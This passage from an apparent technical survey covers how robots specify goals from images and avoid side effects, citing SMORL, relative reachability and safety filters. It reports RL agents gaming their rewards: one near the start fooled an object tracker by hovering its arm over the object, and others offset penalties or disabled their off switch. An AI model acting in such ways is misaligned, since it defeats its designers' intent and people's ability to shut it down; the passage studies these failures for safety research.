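If nothing in the image looks similar enough, the agent gets a fixed negative reward. In terms of the weights above, one object has weight 1 and the others 0, and only that object's "where" part counts. Appearance is used to find the object but adds nothing to the distance, so a mug in slightly different light can still match its goal perfectly.

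At first, Zadaianchuk and colleagues identified the object with SCALOR's tracking, which assumes that two objects can't be in the same position. The agent learned to hold its arm exactly above the object until the tracker identified the arm as the object. It could then collect the reward by moving only the arm to the goal. Zadaianchuk and colleagues therefore switched to matching objects by appearance.

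The user gives the trained agent an ordinary goal image. SCALOR extracts the objects from it, and the agent pursues one of them for a fixed number of steps. The agent then moves on to the next object that is not yet in place, and repeats this until every object is in place or time runs out. Each sub-goal is partial, but together they cover every object SCALOR finds in the goal image. In the table scene, that would include a glass that someone had moved since the photograph was taken. It would probably include the parked arm too, because SCALOR detects the arm as an object and the procedure has no step for excluding it.

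The experiments used a simulated arm that pushed pucks around a table. SMORL and a standard agent that tried to move all the pucks at once did about equally well with two pucks when both received the true positions. With three or four, the standard agent failed to rearrange any, while SMORL still made progress. Zadaianchuk and colleagues tested learning from images with only one or two pucks. SMORL was clearly better than two earlier image-based methods when the pucks started in random places, and about equal to the better of them when the starting places were fixed.

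### Do later sub-goals undo earlier ones?

SMORL treats its sub-goals as independent, but on a crowded table the arm may push the first puck out of place while moving the second. The agent checks which objects are in place, so it would return to the first puck, but it could then disturb the second. Zadaianchuk and colleagues report the average final distance of all pucks from their goals, which includes the effect of any such disturbances but doesn't show how large it was.

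Indirect evidence comes from Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024), in *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, who compared their own agent with a new implementation of SMORL. Both agents received the true positions of three cubes and trained on goals scattered over the table. The test then included goals in which the cubes had to end up next to each other:

| Agent | Scattered goals | Adjacent goals |
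|---|---|---|
| SMORL | 93.2% | 71.6% |
| Entity-centric agent | 97.8% | 96.3% |

Later pushes may have displaced cubes that were already in place, which would explain SMORL's larger drop, although the study didn't count such cases. In another task, the robot had to push two cubes into a narrow corridor in the right order and couldn't pull them out again. SMORL did much worse there than the entity-centric agent, even when SMORL had the true positions and the other agent had only images.

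### A reward that leaves out the robot

The entity-centric agent represents an image as a set of particles. Each particle has a position, a size, a depth, a transparency and a vector for the appearance of the surrounding region. The policy receives the particles from the current and goal images, taken by two cameras, so it can take account of a cube that is in the way of another. SMORL's one-object reward does not account for this.

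The particles have no fixed order, and some may be missing because one object hides another. Haramati, Daniel and Tamar therefore use a version of the Chamfer distance, which matches each particle with its nearest counterpart in the other image. If $X$ is the set of current particles and $Y$ the set of goal particles, a simplified form is

$$D(X,Y) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} D_1\big(x, y^*(x)\big) + \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y} D_1\big(y, x^*(y)\big)$$

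where $y^*(x)$ is the goal particle that best matches $x$, and $x^*(y)$ is the current particle that best matches $y$. The reward is $-D$, averaged over the cameras. (The full version also corrects for several particles matching the same one.) The designer can use appearance to choose the matches and position to calculate $D_1$. This matters if, for example, a red and a blue cube have each ended up at the other's goal. Matching by position alone would give a distance of zero.

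This reward leaves out the robot. Haramati, Daniel and Tamar labelled the particles in 20 images, which took five minutes, and trained a small classifier to tell the objects from everything else. The reward uses only the object particles, though the policy still receives the robot's particles as input. Every cube still counts, so the goal is partial only in that it omits the robot. To leave out the glass in the same way, the person would have to label it as irrelevant and train a new classifier whenever the request changed.

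Calculating the reward from images lowered the success rate. With three cubes, an image-based policy succeeded in 92% of trials when its training reward came from the cubes' true positions, but in 58% when it came from the particles. Haramati, Daniel and Tamar attribute the drop to noisy particles and hidden cubes. SMORL, which also used particles in this test, did worse than the particle-reward policy with three cubes (51% against 58%) but better with two (84% against 77%).

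### More objects than in training

In another experiment, an agent was trained on three cubes, with rewards based on their true positions, and then tested on one to six cubes. A trial succeeded only if every cube reached its goal.

| Cubes | Trials with all cubes in place | Share of cubes in place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 72.3% | 91.2% |
| 6 | 39.8% | 82.6% |

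Part of this decline comes from the stricter test. If each of six cubes independently had a 94.2% chance of reaching its goal, all six would do so about 70% of the time. The actual figure was 39.8%, so the agent also became worse at placing each cube.

The same kind of agent could sort more cubes than it had ever seen at once. When the goal image showed three cubes of different colours and the table held twelve, four of each colour, the agent gathered each group around the goal position for its colour. This is impressive, but it also shows that a goal image only loosely specifies which object should move. If a person had four identical mugs and used a photo of one of them on the right as the goal, the agent might move all four there.

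*EC-Diffuser* (2024) also describes scenes object by object, but it learns by imitating recorded behaviour instead of by trial and error. It too could handle more objects than it was trained on, although its performance depended on the quality of the demonstrations and object descriptions.

Haramati, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion*, added a model that proposes sub-goals. It is a diffusion model, which generates a sample by removing noise step by step. It works together with a policy and a value function, an estimate of how far one scene is from another:

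1. The diffusion model proposes several scenes that might come soon on the way from the current scene to the goal.
2. The system discards those that the value function rates as too far away for the policy.
3. The policy pursues the remaining scene that is closest to the goal for a fixed number of steps, and then the process repeats.

The diffusion model learned to select roughly one object at a time without explicit instruction. With three cubes on the table, its proposed scenes changed an average of 1.36 cubes in tasks that involved moving cubes around and 1.04 in stacking tasks. Models trained to predict a single best sub-goal changed between 2.8 and 3.0 cubes, because they average over several possible next scenes.

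On the hardest image-based task, sub-goals raised success with three cubes from 25.0% to 64.3%. With six cubes, success was only 9.5%. *EC-Diffuser* succeeded on this task only 0.3% of the time from images with three cubes, but reached 44.8% when it received the true positions, so its failures seem to come largely from the image descriptions.

These sub-goals are complete scenes in which most of the other cubes keep their current positions, whereas SMORL's sub-goals leave the other objects out. If the policy pushes one of those cubes aside, the policy therefore moves further from its sub-goal. The final goal is also a complete state, and the agent of Haramati, Qi and colleagues formally reaches it only when the entire state equals the goal state.

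### Variance as a way to say "does not matter"

The weights so far have been binary, so each object is either in the goal or out of it. A goal can also be a probability distribution over end states, so that each quantity can have its own tolerance. *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* (Conkey and Hermans, 2020) presents a planner for such goals, which favors plans whose end states have a high probability under the goal distribution.

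Suppose the goal is a Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. If the planner predicts a single end state $x$, the goal cost becomes

$$C = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

If the quantities vary independently of each other, this is a weighted sum of squared errors:

$$C = \sum_i \frac{(x_i - \mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

The weight of each quantity is one divided by its variance, so a quantity with a large variance hardly affects the cost. For example, the designer could take the mean from the goal image and set the standard deviation to 1 cm for the mug's position and 100 cm for the hand's. A hand 20 cm from its position in the goal image then adds 0.04 to the cost, as much as a mug 2 mm from its own.

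The familiar kinds of goal are special cases of goal distributions. A distribution concentrated on one point represents a single goal state, and a uniform distribution over a region represents a set of equally acceptable states. Distributions can also represent the goal sets of Vélez García and colleagues, since an entry that their query switches off may take any value. A mixture of several distributions can represent alternative goals. In one experiment, Conkey and Hermans gave a robot arm a mixture of grasping poses around an object, some of them out of reach, and the planner found reachable ones without a separate check.

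The main reason given for using distributions is that a robot is often uncertain about its goal, for instance when it has to intercept a moving target. Variance can therefore mean either that the robot doesn't know where the mug should go or that the user doesn't care. The cost function is the same in both cases, but the right behaviour differs. A robot that doesn't know could look again or ask, while one whose user doesn't care can put the mug down.

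### A mug on a saucer, anywhere

Now suppose the photograph shows the mug on a saucer, and the person wants the mug on the saucer but doesn't mind where on the table the two of them end up. Let $m$ and $s$ be their positions along the table in centimetres. The goal cost should be the squared difference of the two positions:

$$C = (m - s)^2$$

If both stood at 80 cm in the photograph, this cost compares with weighted positions as follows:

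| Mug | Saucer | Is the person content? | Mug and saucer each weighted 1 | Mug only | $(m-s)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | yes | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 80 | 30 | no | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 |

No other choice of weights works either. With weight $a$ on the mug and $b$ on the saucer, the cost is $a(m-80)^2 + b(s-80)^2$. For the second row to have zero cost, both weights must be zero, but then the third row has zero cost too. A goal mask has the same limitation because it also ties the mug and the saucer to their positions in the photograph.

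The square expands to $m^2 - 2ms + s^2$, where the middle term multiplies one object's position by the other's. A weighted sum over separate objects never contains such a product, but a Gaussian goal can include it through the off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma$, which describe how two quantities vary together. Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021) use this in *DisCo RL* to express goals such as packing items into a box wherever the box is.

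For the saucer, give both positions a mean of 80, a variance of $V$ and a covariance of $V - \tfrac12$. The cost is then

$$C = (m-s)^2 + \frac{(m+s-160)^2}{4V-1}$$

The second term penalises the pair for being away from where it was photographed, and it shrinks as $V$ grows. With a standard deviation of one metre ($V = 10{,}000$), the second row of the table scores 0.25 and the third about 2,500.

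The same approach covers "put the mug beside the glass", with $C = (m - g - d)^2$, where $g$ is the position of the glass and $d$ is the distance between the two in the goal image. The image sets this distance but neither object's position. The robot may reduce these costs by moving the saucer under the mug or the glass towards the mug. If the saucer should stay put, the designer has to add a term that penalizes moving it from its starting position.

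### Learned yes-or-no facts

In a symbolic planner, "the mug is on the saucer" can be a single fact. Someone usually has to define such facts by hand, but Ajith and Chamzas (2026), in *STRIPS-WM*, learned them from images. Their system receives a large number of examples, each with an image, the number of a high-level action and the image after that action. It doesn't receive the names or positions of objects. It learns in three stages:

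1. A network assigns each image a discrete code, chosen so that the code and the action predict the next code. The codes and actions form a graph of situations.
2. A solver gives each situation a list of yes-or-no facts, and each action a list of facts that it requires and facts that it changes. It looks for lists that explain the recorded transitions with as few exceptions as possible.
3. A second network learns to read these facts from an image.

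A goal image then becomes a list of facts, and an ordinary search finds the shortest sequence of actions that makes those facts true. The system learned 9 facts for a block-stacking task with 16 situations and 35 for a table-setting task with five objects. It solved every test problem in block stacking and in a version of table setting with real photographs, but its success rate fell on longer problems in simulated table setting.

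This removes many incidental differences without a mask. A shadow doesn't affect which actions are possible or what they do, so it doesn't need to be included in the facts. This happened with the real photographs, which contained 71 different arrangements. The first stage split these into 111 situations, presumably because some images of the same arrangement looked different, but the solver gave those situations only 71 distinct lists of facts.

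But the search stops only when every fact in its list matches the list from the goal image, so every movable object must be where the photograph shows it. If someone has moved the fork since the photograph was taken, the robot has to move it back. Fikes and Nilsson's original STRIPS goals, by contrast, listed only the facts that mattered.

It would be easy to make the search stop as soon as a chosen subset of the facts matches. Choosing the subset is difficult because the solver invents the facts, so they have no names, and a person who cares only about the mug can't tell which of the 35 concern it. The facts are also coarse. They distinguish the positions that the robot's actions normally lead to. When an object landed between these positions, Ajith and Chamzas's system read the facts unreliably and could not recover.

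### Choosing what counts

A weighted goal is only as good as its weights. Suppose the photograph shows the mug on the right with the arm parked, and someone has moved the glass since. There are several ways to decide what counts:

| Who or what decides | Does the parked arm count? | Does the old place of the glass count? |
|---|---|---|
| A person points at the mug | no | no |
| A person names the mug | no | no, unless the system confuses the two |
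| The system takes whatever differs from the current view | yes | yes |
| The system compares several examples of the finished task | if the arm is parked in nearly all of them | if the glass stands there in nearly all of them |

Pointing at objects is the most direct way to name them. It keeps differences in other objects out of the goal, but the person has to mark everything that matters, including the mug's saucer if there is one. Pointing also doesn't specify which properties of an object matter. If the cost function compares everything about the marked mug, the goal still includes the mug's lighting and handle direction in the goal image. The click-based cost function in *Visual Foresight* avoids this because it measures only where a point ends up.

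Language can pick out objects, properties and relations, as in "put the mug on the saucer, any way round". A system must then turn the sentence into the right weights or facts. The detector in Wang and colleagues' study chose the wrong object more often as more objects appeared. Such an error selects the wrong thing, but it doesn't make every difference between the two pictures part of the goal again.

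Treating every difference between the current view and the goal image as part of the goal requires no effort from the person. But, as with *Slot-JEPA*'s change-based weights, it puts every incidental difference the system can detect back into the goal. SMORL in effect does the same at test time, because it works through all the objects that are not where the goal image shows them. A threshold could remove faint shadows, but not a robot arm parked in a different position. The rule would be reasonable if the person made the goal image by editing the current camera view, because then every difference would be intentional.

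Inferring the weights from examples is more promising when the person can supply enough examples. Nasiriany and colleagues used 30 to 50 examples of the finished task and fitted a Gaussian to them. The weights come from the inverse covariance matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$, so properties that vary less across the examples count more. If the mug's position varies by 1 cm and the glass's by 20 cm, the mug's position counts 400 times as much. They also set small entries of $\Sigma^{-1}$ to zero. The policy receives the mean and covariance as inputs, so one policy can pursue many goals.

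In one test, a simulated arm had to put a red object in a box and ignore three others. The agent ended about as close to the goal as one trained with the true reward. VICE, an earlier method that trains a classifier to recognise successful scenes, did worse and often failed to learn from so few examples. A version that worked from images learned to move the hand to a fixed place despite visual distractions. This suggests that the method doesn't need a separate, named entry for each object, although the task didn't involve moving any objects.

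A system can also learn from examples to select one object from a new goal. For each object, Nasiriany and colleagues collected pairs of states, one with that object already in place and one with the whole task finished. The chosen object's position is the same in both states, while the other objects' positions in the first state barely predict where they end up. A Gaussian fitted to the pairs can therefore turn a new final state into a goal that specifies the chosen object's position closely but leaves the others mostly free. Agents that pursued these goals one after another completed far more of the task than an agent that aimed at the whole final state, although that agent didn't have the example pairs.

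The examples have to vary in everything that doesn't matter to the goal. If the person photographs the finished scene thirty times and never moves the glass, the glass's position has almost no variance and gets a very large weight. To prevent this, the person would have to move the glass, the arm and the lamp between photographs, which is much more work than pointing at the mug.

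## What happens to the objects that the goal leaves out?

Once a person has pointed at the mug, everything else on the table has a weight of zero in the goal cost, so a plan has the same cost whether the glass stays upright, slides away or falls off the table. The planner will pick a plan that knocks the glass over if doing so puts the mug a millimetre closer to its goal.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) quotes a general form of this argument, which Amodei and colleagues made about objective functions in 2016. They argued that an agent whose objective covers only one aspect of its environment may cause major disruptions elsewhere if that gives it "even a tiny advantage" in its task.

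### Two plans for one mug

Suppose the planner must choose between two plans. In plan A, the arm takes the direct route, places the mug exactly at its goal and pushes the glass 20 cm aside. In plan B, it goes around the glass and leaves the mug 1 cm from its goal. For simplicity, the planner minimises the squared distance to the goal in centimetres, and the whole-image goal covers only the positions of the mug and the glass.

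| Goal cost | Plan A | Plan B | Planner picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug only | 0 | 1 | A |
| Whole image, glass photographed where it stands now | 400 | 1 | B |
| Whole image, glass photographed 20 cm aside | 0 | 401 | A |
| Mug, plus $\lambda$ times the glass's squared displacement from its start | $400\lambda$ | 1 | B if $\lambda > 1/400$ |

In the third row, the photograph shows the glass exactly where plan A would push it, so the planner moves the glass to match the picture. With the mug-only goal, it also moves the glass, but only because the glass is in the way.

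The penalty in the last row measures how far the glass moves from where the robot found it, so it protects the glass wherever the glass stood in the photograph. If the penalty has weight $\lambda$, the planner will push the glass up to $e/\sqrt{\lambda}$ centimetres to remove a mug error of $e$ centimetres. For each centimetre of mug error, that is 20 cm if $\lambda = 1/400$ and 1 cm if $\lambda = 1$. The limit grows without bound as $\lambda$ approaches zero.

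Displacement alone is a poor measure of harm. A glass that topples on the spot may move only 5 cm, which incurs a sixteenth of the penalty for a harmless 20 cm slide. The penalty therefore also has to cover the glass's tilt.

### Bring to the goal, keep, or leave free

The penalty gives the glass a status that it had under neither the whole-image goal nor the mug-only goal. An object can have one of three:

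| Status | What the planner compares the object with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bring to goal | the goal image | the mug |
| Keep as it is | the camera view before the robot moves | the glass |
| Free | nothing | the robot's arm |

If $G$ is the set of objects to bring to the goal and $K$ the set to keep, the cost becomes

$$C = \sum_{k \in G} w_k\, d(\hat s_k, g_k) + \sum_{k \in K} \lambda_k\, d(\hat s_k, s_{0,k})$$

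The first sum is the weighted cost from the previous section. The second compares each object in $K$ with $s_{0,k}$, its description at the start. The robot already takes a camera image before it acts, so this comparison needs no extra photograph. The status can also differ between properties of one object. For example, if the mug is full, the robot should move it to its goal position and keep it upright.

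A whole-image goal puts every object in the first row of the table, and a mug-only goal puts everything except the mug in the last. With all three statuses available, a designer can ignore the parked arm and still protect the glass. But someone has to assign the statuses, and the person giving the goal will not mention most of the objects in the scene. If unmentioned objects are free, the robot may break one. If the robot has to keep them all as they are, it may take a longer route or find no plan.

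### Asking which objects may move

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, chose the cautious default and let the agent ask questions. They describe the world as a list of features, such as the position of each box and the state of each door, and sort them into three groups:

- Free features, which the agent knows it may change.
- Locked features, which it knows it must not change.
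- Unknown features, which nobody has told it about.

The free features include whatever the task requires the agent to change, so the mug and the arm would both be free. The agent treats unknown features as locked until a person says otherwise, and it never enters a state in which a locked feature differs from its starting value, even briefly. In the table scene, this is like giving the glass an infinite weight at every moment of the plan.

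In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet and dirties it. The other routes lead through a closed door, which the robot has to open, and past some boxes. On two of these routes it moves a box out of the way, and on the slowest it walks around them all. To find out what is worth asking about, the agent does the following:

1. It plans as if it could change every unknown feature. The best plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant.
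2. It locks the carpet and plans again. The new plan moves a box and opens the door, so both of these are relevant too.
3. It locks other combinations of the relevant features and plans again, until no new ones turn up. This adds a second box.

A third box and another door don't appear in any of these plans, so the agent doesn't ask about them. The method also skips combinations whose best plan is already known, and here it planned for only 5 of the 16.

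The agent may still have more relevant features than the person is willing to answer questions about. Zhang and colleagues allow it a single query about a fixed number of features, and it chooses the query with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose our robot already has a safe but slow plan and may ask about one object. Moving the newspaper would save 10 seconds, moving the glass 6 and moving the sugar bowl 2. If the robot asks about the newspaper, the worst case is that the newspaper has to stay but the glass could have moved, so the robot misses a saving of 6 seconds. If it asks about the glass or the sugar bowl, it may miss the 10 seconds from moving the newspaper, so it asks about the newspaper.

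They tested the method on 1,500 small grids with ten randomly placed carpets. It always found a query with the smallest possible worst-case regret, and was much faster than checking every query. A greedy method that builds up the query step by step did about as well when the query was short, but worse when it was longer.

If every route disturbs something, the cautious default leaves the agent with no plan. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) addresses this case by having the agent ask about as few features as possible until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

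Both papers give the agent a complete model of the world and a list of named features. A robot that works from images has only a learned model and would have to get its features from slots or a detector. It could ask about an object by outlining it in the camera view, but if one slot covers both the glass and the spoon, the answer will be ambiguous.

### An obstacle that has to move

Sometimes the robot can't do the task without disturbing a bystander. If the glass stands directly in front of the mug, a robot that is forbidden to touch the glass can't begin. A finite penalty for moving the glass handles this case better. Suppose the mug has 50 cm to go and the robot must first slide the glass 10 cm. The total penalty is 2,500 if the robot does nothing and $100\lambda$ if it slides the glass and completes the task, so it goes ahead if $\lambda$ is below 25. Any weight between 1/400 and 25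 leads to the right choice both here and between plans A and B.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, make the same case for agents that learn from rewards. They subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $d$ measures how far the state has moved from a baseline state $s'$. With a moderate $\beta$, an agent crossing a room takes a few more steps to avoid breaking a vase, because the penalty outweighs the small gain from walking through it. The agent still breaks the eggs it needs for an omelette, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty.

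A moderate $\beta$ is hard to find. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values in each environment and kept the one that did best on a measure, hidden from the agent, of what the designer really wanted. A person with a new request has no such measure for choosing $\beta$.

*Planning with Minimal Disruption* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2025) looks for symbolic plans that change as few facts of the initial state as possible. The authors point out that in some tasks nobody can tell in advance which facts can stay true without making the task unsolvable. This favours minimising changes over specifying a fixed list of facts to keep. But simply counting changes treats a moved newspaper and a broken glass alike, so the facts would still need weights.

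Another option is to let the robot move the glass if it puts it back. Zhang and colleagues call features like this revertible. In their office example, a door may be open during the task as long as the robot closes it before the end. Putting things back often adds only a few seconds, and this rule would suit many of the objects on a table.

### When someone else moves the glass

The penalty so far compares the glass's position with where it stood at the start. If the person picks up the glass during the task, drinks and sets it down 15 cm further back, the robot can reduce the penalty by returning the glass to its starting position.

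Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. They demonstrate it in a small grid representing a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent only has to walk to a goal square. When its penalty was based on a comparison with the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the dish couldn't be restored once the customer ate it.

The penalty needs a different baseline, and each of the candidates has its own weakness:

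| Baseline | Where the glass ought to be | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | where it was when the robot started | the robot reverses other people's changes |
| Inaction | where it would be if the robot had never acted | the robot reverses its own useful work |
| Stepwise inaction | where it would be if the robot had skipped its last action | the robot has no reason to repair earlier damage |

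The inaction baseline works poorly when the task is to prevent something. In another grid, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. To remove the deviation, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. The stepwise baseline penalizes each change only once, when the agent makes it, so the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back.

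The simple stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. The remedy is to predict what would happen from both the actual state and the baseline state if the agent did nothing from then on, and to compare the two predictions over time.

Their experiments support the stepwise baseline, but they don't show that a penalty is always needed. Without one, the agent performed almost perfectly with the vase and left the sushi alone most of the time. Both tests mainly measure the problems that a badly designed penalty causes. In a third grid, described below, the agent does fail without a penalty.

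A robot that replans often could approximate the stepwise baseline by taking the latest camera image as its new reference for the glass. If nothing else in the scene moves, this matches the stepwise baseline exactly. But if the penalty uses squared distance, the robot can then reduce it by splitting one long shove into several short ones. A single 20 cm shove adds a penalty of $400\lambda$, while ten shoves of 2 cm add $4\lambda$ each, or $40\lambda$ in total. Using plain distance removes this advantage, since the penalty is then $20\lambda$ either way.

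In a busy kitchen, the robot also has to work out which changes it caused. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a world model trained on ordinary recordings can't do this by itself. Its prediction for a different action averages over everything that might have been going on and ignores what actually happened. The proposed correction takes the difference between the observed outcome and the model's prediction for the actual action, and adds it to the prediction for the different action. Suppose the glass started at 10 cm and is now at 30 cm. The model predicts 12 cm given what the robot did, and 10 cm if it had done nothing. Something else must have caused the unexplained 18 cm, so without the robot the glass would be at about 28 cm, and the robot is responsible for only 2 cm. This assumes that the two effects add up, which seems fine for a nudge, but not if the nudge made a person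 grab the glass.

"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car then carries no penalty, because the coffee would have spilled in the baseline too. A robot arm that goes limp when switched off has the same problem. If it is holding the mug above the glass, the glass breaks in the baseline too. Defining inaction as "hold still" fixes this for the arm, as "follow the road" would for the car, but Krakovna and colleagues note that it is hard to find a definition that works for every task.

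### Damage that the last frame doesn't show

A cost computed at the end of the plan can't reflect that the robot knocked over a glass and stood it up again. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) gives examples from robot runs that completed their tasks. In one, the contact force spiked and returned to normal within a single control step. In another, the robot displaced a bystander object, which stayed out of place until the end. The last frame would show the displaced object but not the force.

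The world model predicts every step on the way to the end of a plan, so the planner can check the glass at each of them and charge for the worst moment:

$$\lambda_k \max_t\, d(\hat s_{k,t}, s_{0,k})$$

Applied to position, this would also penalize the robot for lifting the glass aside and putting it back. A better rule limits some properties throughout the task and others only at the end. *Back to the Future* (2026) describes a planner for pulling an object out of clutter that limits how far every other object tilts at each step, but only at the end limits how far each one is from its original position. The robot can therefore nudge objects aside to open a path.

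No such check can detect changes that leave no trace in the image, such as a hairline crack or a glass that has rolled behind the kettle. A force sensor could catch some of these. Other changes are visible in principle but hard for a model to interpret. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested whether vision-language models can detect from camera images that a robot has reached a state it can't undo. Qwen2-VL, when prompted, could do this almost not at all. A linear readout from frozen image features was accurate, much as Sakib and colleagues found for object positions, but it did not transfer from one family of manipulation tasks to another.

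### Penalties for lost options

Whether the robot can undo a change may matter more than how far an object has moved. Krakovna and colleagues build their penalty on this. For each of the $N$ possible states, they ask how easily the agent could reach it from its current state and from the baseline state, and average the losses:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \max\{0,\; R(\text{baseline}, x) - R(\text{current}, x)\}$$

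This measure is called relative reachability. In the simplest version, $R(y, x)$ is 1 if the agent can get from state $y$ to state $x$ and 0 otherwise. A discounted version assigns lower values to states that take longer to reach.

An older measure depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. In the third grid, a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing the box into a corner is the shortest solution, but the agent can't get it out again. Pushing it sideways takes slightly longer and leaves it movable. In either case the agent ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact starting state, so the older measure penalizes both equally. The agent pushed the box into the corner with the older measure and with no penalty,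 but took the longer way with relative reachability.

We can work out the measure by hand for two glasses, each of which can be on the left, on the right or broken. That makes nine arrangements, and the robot can reach all of them if it starts with both glasses intact.

| Glasses broken | Arrangements still reachable | Older measure | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0 | 0 |
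| One | 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |

Relative reachability penalizes breaking the second glass only a third as much as breaking the first. The added penalty keeps shrinking with each further glass, so a robot that has already broken several would have little reason to avoid breaking the next. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, since people care about some far more than others, and suitable weights could also correct the shrinking penalty.

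This version would not penalize Plan A for sliding an intact glass, because the robot can slide it back. The discounted version would add a small penalty for the time it takes to put the glass back, but it still measures lost options, and the person may just want the glass within reach. Relative reachability works best as an addition to the "keep" term, so that breaking a glass is penalized more than moving it.

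Turner and colleagues replace states with goals. Their agent has a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its own, and for each of them it estimates $Q_i(s,a)$, the most reward of kind $i$ that it could still collect after taking action $a$. The penalty compares this with doing nothing ($\varnothing$):

$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

Attainable utility preservation penalises an agent for changing how much it could earn from a set of auxiliary rewards. If one of these rewards happens to favour states with a glass on the left, breaking the glass lowers what the agent could earn from it. Surprisingly, the auxiliary rewards can be random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in small grids. Turner and colleagues explain this by a correlation between goals, since an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others.

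Because it uses the absolute value, the penalty also applies when the agent gains abilities, which is meant to keep people in control. An agent that disables its own off switch can earn more of every reward, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues confirmed this with the inaction baseline. Agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalized for gains as well did not. They add that the absolute-value penalty can also hinder desirable changes.

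Delayed effects are a problem here too. If the agent can still disable the switch one step later, it loses almost nothing by waiting. In Turner and colleagues' example, disabling the switch now adds only 1 to the penalty before scaling. Comparing it with being shut down would add 250 at their default settings. Their model-free agent failed this test because it compares only one step.

Scale has been the main objection to both measures. Exact relative reachability requires comparing all pairs of states, which is impossible for anything much larger than a toy grid. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced large, fast-changing grid puzzles, concluded that both measures needed further research before they could work there. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then applied attainable utility to four SafeLife tasks with a single random auxiliary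 reward. The agent completed its tasks with modest overhead and avoided many side effects. This is a good answer to the objection about scale, but SafeLife is still a grid with exact rules, and a table full of crockery is harder to simulate.

More recent work keeps the basic design. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also adopts the stepwise inaction baseline. *Learning to Undo* (2025) subtracts a penalty for actions that are hard to reverse, and when an action turns out badly, it returns the agent to the previous state. The method stores its estimates in a table with an entry for each state and action, so it suits small simulated worlds. A physical robot can't use this reset to undo damage such as a broken glass.

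### Learned models and real robots

Robot researchers seem to specify directly what must not happen and use a learned model to predict whether it will, rather than penalising lost options in general.

The planner in *Back to the Future* generates candidate plans, runs them through its learned model and discards those in which a bystander moves or tilts beyond its tolerance. It then chooses among the rest by cost. If no candidate passes, the robot holds the target still for that cycle. The tolerance removes the need to choose $\lambda$, because the planner rejects any plan predicted to topple a glass, however well it does on the target. But this relies on accurate predictions of how the glass responds to contact, and Sakib and colleagues found that their learned world model was too coarse for contact.

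Another design adds a safety filter, a separate network that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would lead to trouble. Let $h(s)$ be a margin that is negative whenever the robot violates the constraint. The filter learns the value

$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} h(s_t)$$

which is the margin at the worst moment, assuming the robot does its best to stay safe from now on. If $V$ is negative, the robot can no longer avoid a violation. Because the formula takes the minimum over time, a glass that falls and is upright again by the end still counts.

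*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains such a filter inside a learned world model. In one simulated task, the robot may touch, push and tilt the objects around it as long as none falls over. In another task, a real Franka arm must avoid spilling sweets from an open bag. In both cases a classifier learns to recognise failures from examples, so the constraint is fixed once training ends.

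*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user change the constraint with a picture of what must not happen. A person operated a Franka arm to sweep sweets across a table, and the filter intervened when the sweets approached the region shown in the picture. The world model was DINO-WM, trained on 1,300 recordings.

A picture of a forbidden scene has the same defect as a goal image, because it also shows the arm and everything else in view. Agrawal and colleagues found that plain similarity between DINOv2 features gave useless safety estimates. They had to train a small extra network to bring out the objects' positions, using 300 recordings labelled with those positions. With it, the filter kept the sweets out of the forbidden region almost all the time. In a simulated driving task, the same kind of network raised the share of safe runs from 84% to 92%. The method assumes that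 the forbidden scene resembles something in the training recordings, so a picture of a broken glass would work only if the recordings included one.

Instructions in words avoid this ambiguity. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a filter that takes instructions such as "avoid the wine bottle". The filter doesn't protect objects that the instruction leaves out, which is the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' default. In simulation, a robot had to move a block past a milk box, a wine bottle and a book, or wipe up dirt around them.

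| | Task success | Runs with a forbidden collision |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the block, no filter | 100% | 76% |
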